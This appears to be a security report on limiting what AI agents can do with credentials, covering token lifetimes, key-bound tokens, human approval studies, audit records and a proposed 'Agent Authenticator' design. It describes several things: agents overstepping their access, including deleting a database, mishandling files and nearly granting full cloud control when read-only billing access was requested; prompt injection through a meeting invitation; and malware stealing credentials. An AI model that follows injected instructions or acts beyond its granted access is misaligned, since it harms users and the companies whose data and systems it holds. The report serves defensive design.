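The table assumes that the company stops the misuse as soon as it notices. The people Akeyless surveyed expected to need another six days to contain and repair the damage.

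The 14 hours is the respondents' estimate, not a measurement. Akeyless' *The 2026 State of AI Agent Identity Security Report* (2026) says organizations "estimate it would take" this long, while the press release, Akeyless' *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026), says "it takes" this long. A few slow answers also raise the average. About 39% of respondents said their controls would prevent the problem or they would notice it within minutes, and another 38% said within hours. Only 8% expected to need more than a day, but if we count each of their answers as the midpoint of the range they chose, those answers account for about 11 of the 14 hours.

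None of the respondents said they would probably miss a compromised agent, which seems optimistic. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. In 48% of cases, the first evidence came from outside the company. The cases included break-ins of every kind, and companies tend to hire investigators for serious ones, so the median isn't an estimate for compromised agents. Detection time also depends on the kind of harm. PocketOS's founder noticed the deleted database within minutes, but an agent that copies customer records could go unnoticed for weeks.

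A company can limit the damage by limiting token renewal. If Larkfield's report takes 20 minutes, its agent needs one token and no renewals, so misuse through that token can't last more than an hour. An agent that works all day needs renewals, and someone or something has to decide whether it is still doing its job. Surapani and colleagues point out that tokens expire at a set time regardless of the task, so a token can remain valid after a job is finished or expire halfway through it. They found no standard way to withdraw access when a task changes, especially if the agent has already passed work to other agents.

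### Thieves who need less than an hour

Malware can also steal temporary credentials from a running machine. Datadog reports that the Shai-Hulud family looks for them in the instance metadata service. One variant, Mini Shai-Hulud, has code to run malicious programs on the victim's virtual machines through an Amazon management service. Such programs can give a thief access that lasts much longer than the hour for which the stolen credentials work. A thief can also keep access by creating new users and keys, as the attacker in Sygnia's case did.

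The median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Kutscher. It fell because the first group now often installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. A stolen one-hour credential would usually have expired before the hand-off in 2022, but would usually still be valid in 2025.

Short lifetimes still make theft harder, because the thief has to take the credential while it works and use it soon.

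### Making a copied credential useless

Demonstrating Proof of Possession, the OAuth addition that NIST recommends, produces key-bound tokens, which work only with the program's private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the token. With every request, the program sends the token and a short signed proof containing the time and the address it is contacting. The service checks the proof against the fingerprint.

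The protection depends on where the program keeps its private key. If the key is in a file beside the token, malware can copy both. Many computers have a security chip that signs requests without releasing the key, so malware can't copy it. But malware on the same machine may still be able to use the chip to sign its own requests. An attacker who misleads an agent doesn't need to steal the key or the token, because the agent's own requests carry valid proofs.

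A thief who gets Amazon's temporary credentials from the metadata service can sign requests with them, because the service supplies the signing secret along with the token. A company can restrict where the credentials work, for example by accepting requests only from its own network. This kind of rule protected Okta's Salesforce data when thieves had one of its Drift tokens.

Datadog found that 55% of organizations on Amazon's cloud had a "data perimeter" in 2026, up from 40% in 2025. A data perimeter is a set of rules that accept requests only from trusted accounts or networks. Part of the increase may come from three newer types of rule condition that Datadog added to its count in 2026. If some companies check only the account, the share that limits networks is below 55%. A rule that admits only the company's own accounts blocks outside accounts, but a thief can still get in with a credential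 stolen from one of the company's accounts. Most companies set these rules on individual storage buckets, and only 2.3% use service control policies to set them for many accounts at once.

Network limits don't help when malware runs inside the network, and they don't stop mistakes by an agent on an approved machine. They are also awkward for an agent on a laptop that moves between home and office.

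### Why a permission doesn't settle the purpose

Larkfield's agent could have a key-bound token, run on the right machine and still email the sales report to the wrong person. Surapani and colleagues compare credentials by what they can express, and none of the credentials fully expresses what the user wanted. The table simplifies their comparison.

| Credential | What a service can learn from it | What it leaves out |
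|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Which account the key belongs to | The task, the person behind it and when the authority should end |
| OAuth token | Which resources and kinds of action someone approved | Most details of the task, such as who should receive an email |
| OpenID Connect identity statement | Who the person is | Whether that person approved this action |
| Key-bound token | The same as an OAuth token, and that the sender holds the key | Whether the action fits the task |
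| Workload identity | Which program is running | The person it is working for |
| Verifiable credential, a signed digital statement about its holder | Detailed claims about an agent, its owner or its authority | Whether to trust the issuer, and often whether the claims still hold |

Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, with a limit of $1,500. The agent finds a flight for $847. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry details such as a spending limit, so a payment service could refuse anything above $1,500. But the service would accept a $1,400 flight, because it has no way to check whether the agent found a cheaper one. Someone has to turn the user's words into rules that a service can check. If the agent's own model does this, an attacker who misleads the model may also get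 it to write looser rules.

Narrow permissions work well when the unwanted action is of a different kind from the task. In another of their examples, a user asks an assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. If the assistant may only read that week's calendar, it cannot open the salary record or send the email, even if nobody recognizes the request as an attack.

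If the user wants the summary emailed to a client, the assistant needs permission to send email. The email service receives a valid token and an outside recipient whether the message contains the summary or the salary details. Unless the service can check who the approved recipient is or where the request came from, it has to allow both messages or block both. A check inside the agent's software has access to more of this context, but the agent may be able to reach the email service by another route. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both places.

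An agent can also combine facts that it is allowed to read separately. With access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts, it could work out a relationship that none of these sources reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues rated ten kinds of security mechanism and found that, at best, they only partly limit what an agent learns this way.

### What people do when an agent asks for approval

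A company can require approval for serious actions from the person who gave the agent its task, since that person knows the task's purpose. But there is only weak evidence that people read approval requests carefully.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so people with real projects may be more careful. But the low stakes don't explain the decline, because they were the same throughout the session.

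An automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands in the test. Anthropic was explaining why it had made this check the default, so it had a reason to want manual approval to look bad. Unlike a token, the check can compare an action with what the user asked for. Inside Anthropic, it stopped Claude from assigning a role with full control of a cloud account when the request was for read-only access to billing. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

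*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, and 21% said they often do so for reading secrets or other sensitive files. Approving at least one kind of action this way was almost as common among developers who carefully review most of the agent's code (61%) as among the rest (67%). It was more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), and most of this gap remained after the researchers accounted for how much each developer used agents. Warning developers about past incidents may therefore change little.

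Some approval requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people did better with plainly worded requests and fewer of them. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Nearly a third of their wrong approvals were for a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight,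 which many people would welcome. They blocked 68% of the other six. Yan's participants and tasks differed too much from Anthropic's for a comparison to show how much the wording helped.

Other participants in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of the rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions outside its task. For a third group, a model screened the actions first and referred all seven unwanted ones to the participants, who still approved 46% of them.

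For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may just be tired of being asked. A tool that learns from such approvals could grant access that nobody thought about.

Surapani and colleagues would reserve human approval for actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The request should show what the action affects and what prompted it, and let the person approve it once, narrow it or refuse. "Delete the production database and its backups" is much easier to refuse than a line of code containing a volume's ID.

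### Do tight limits make agents less useful?

An agent is useful partly because it works out its own steps, so a company can't always list the permissions the agent will need. If each step of a 40-step task had a 1% chance of needing a permission the agent lacks, the agent would be refused at least once in about a third of such tasks. If every refusal means waiting for an administrator, the company may decide to give the agent broad access.

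Users already loosen limits that slow them down. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Companies can instead confine an agent to a sandbox, an environment with limited access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

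Fewer interruptions may also mean more work gets done. Among business customers that adopted the automated check, its users submit about 25% more code changes, though they may already have been more active. That figure concerns approvals, and none of the figures measures how much work an agent loses when a company narrows the agent's credentials. Yan's experiment comes closest. Participants who reviewed each action allowed 94.1% of the actions the task needed and blocked more than half of the others, but they were judging single actions, not writing permissions in advance. Surapani and colleagues want future tests of least privilege to count wrongly refused tasks as well as prevented attacks.

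Limits can also make people willing to give agents more work. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to allow more autonomy, in more than half of their responses they asked for agents with clear limits, visible actions or a way to undo those actions.

A narrow scope is more practical for some jobs than others. Larkfield's nightly report uses the same bucket every time, so limiting its role to that bucket causes almost no inconvenience. An agent that investigates why a website is slow may need logs, settings and a database, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. The company could let the agent read all of these but change none of them. It should then be careful about also letting the agent send messages, because the agent could leak what it reads.

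### Tying each action to an agent and a person

After something goes wrong, a company needs to know which agent acted, who asked for the task and which permission the agent used. A delegation token can identify both the agent and the person, but Surapani and colleagues found that the connection between them is often lost when one agent passes work to another. The last service in the chain then records a valid credential that can't be traced to a person. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they log or audit what their agents do, although some of their employers may do it for them.

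Records of an agent's actions don't prevent misuse, but someone who checks them can notice it sooner. The agent mustn't be able to edit the records, and the company has to keep them long enough. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, so a company that deletes its records after 90 days couldn't find out how such intruders got in. Complete records also contain private data, which makes them worth stealing.

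Even a signed record can prove only that someone's key was used to approve a task, not that the person understood what would follow. For example, someone who approves "tidy up the storage" may not have meant for the backups to be deleted.

### The Agent Authenticator proposal

*Agent Authenticator*, published in November 2026 by the independent researcher Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, combines most of these measures in one design. It borrows from passkeys, which let people log in with a key held on their own device instead of a password. A separate program, the authenticator, holds the agent's keys in a security chip, with a different key for each service. An action would go through these steps:

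1. A person uses a passkey to sign a "mandate" that lists the services the agent may use, what it may do there, which actions need fresh approval and when the mandate ends.
2. When the agent wants to act, the authenticator checks the mandate. The software running the agent supplies the service's address from the live connection, so a misled model can't name a false one.
3. If the action needs approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone. The approval covers that action only, and nobody can reuse it.
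4. The authenticator signs the request and adds it to a record that shows any later tampering. It records refusals too.
5. The service checks the signature, the mandate and any approval, then issues a short-lived, key-bound token.

An agent can pass part of its task to another agent only by giving it a narrower mandate than its own. If a service doesn't support the design, the authenticator can obtain an ordinary token and keep it away from the model.

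Ganesan, who created the design, expects that it would have blocked three of five past incidents, including Shai-Hulud, and contained the other two. Ganesan hasn't built a full version, and the paper contains no measurements of speed or ease of use and no formal proof of security.

Ganesan acknowledges several weaknesses. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked the chip for a signature, so the authenticator relies on a software check that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat. Ganesan also says that researchers still need to test whether people read the approval requests. The Shai-Hulud result depends partly on this, because a developer has to refuse to publish an infected package. Anthropic found that only about 5% of testers refused a dangerous command late in a session, so a company would be wise to keep the list of actions needing approval short. The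 agent can also still misuse whatever the mandate allows. For example, if it may email customers without asking, it can send one customer's invoice to another.
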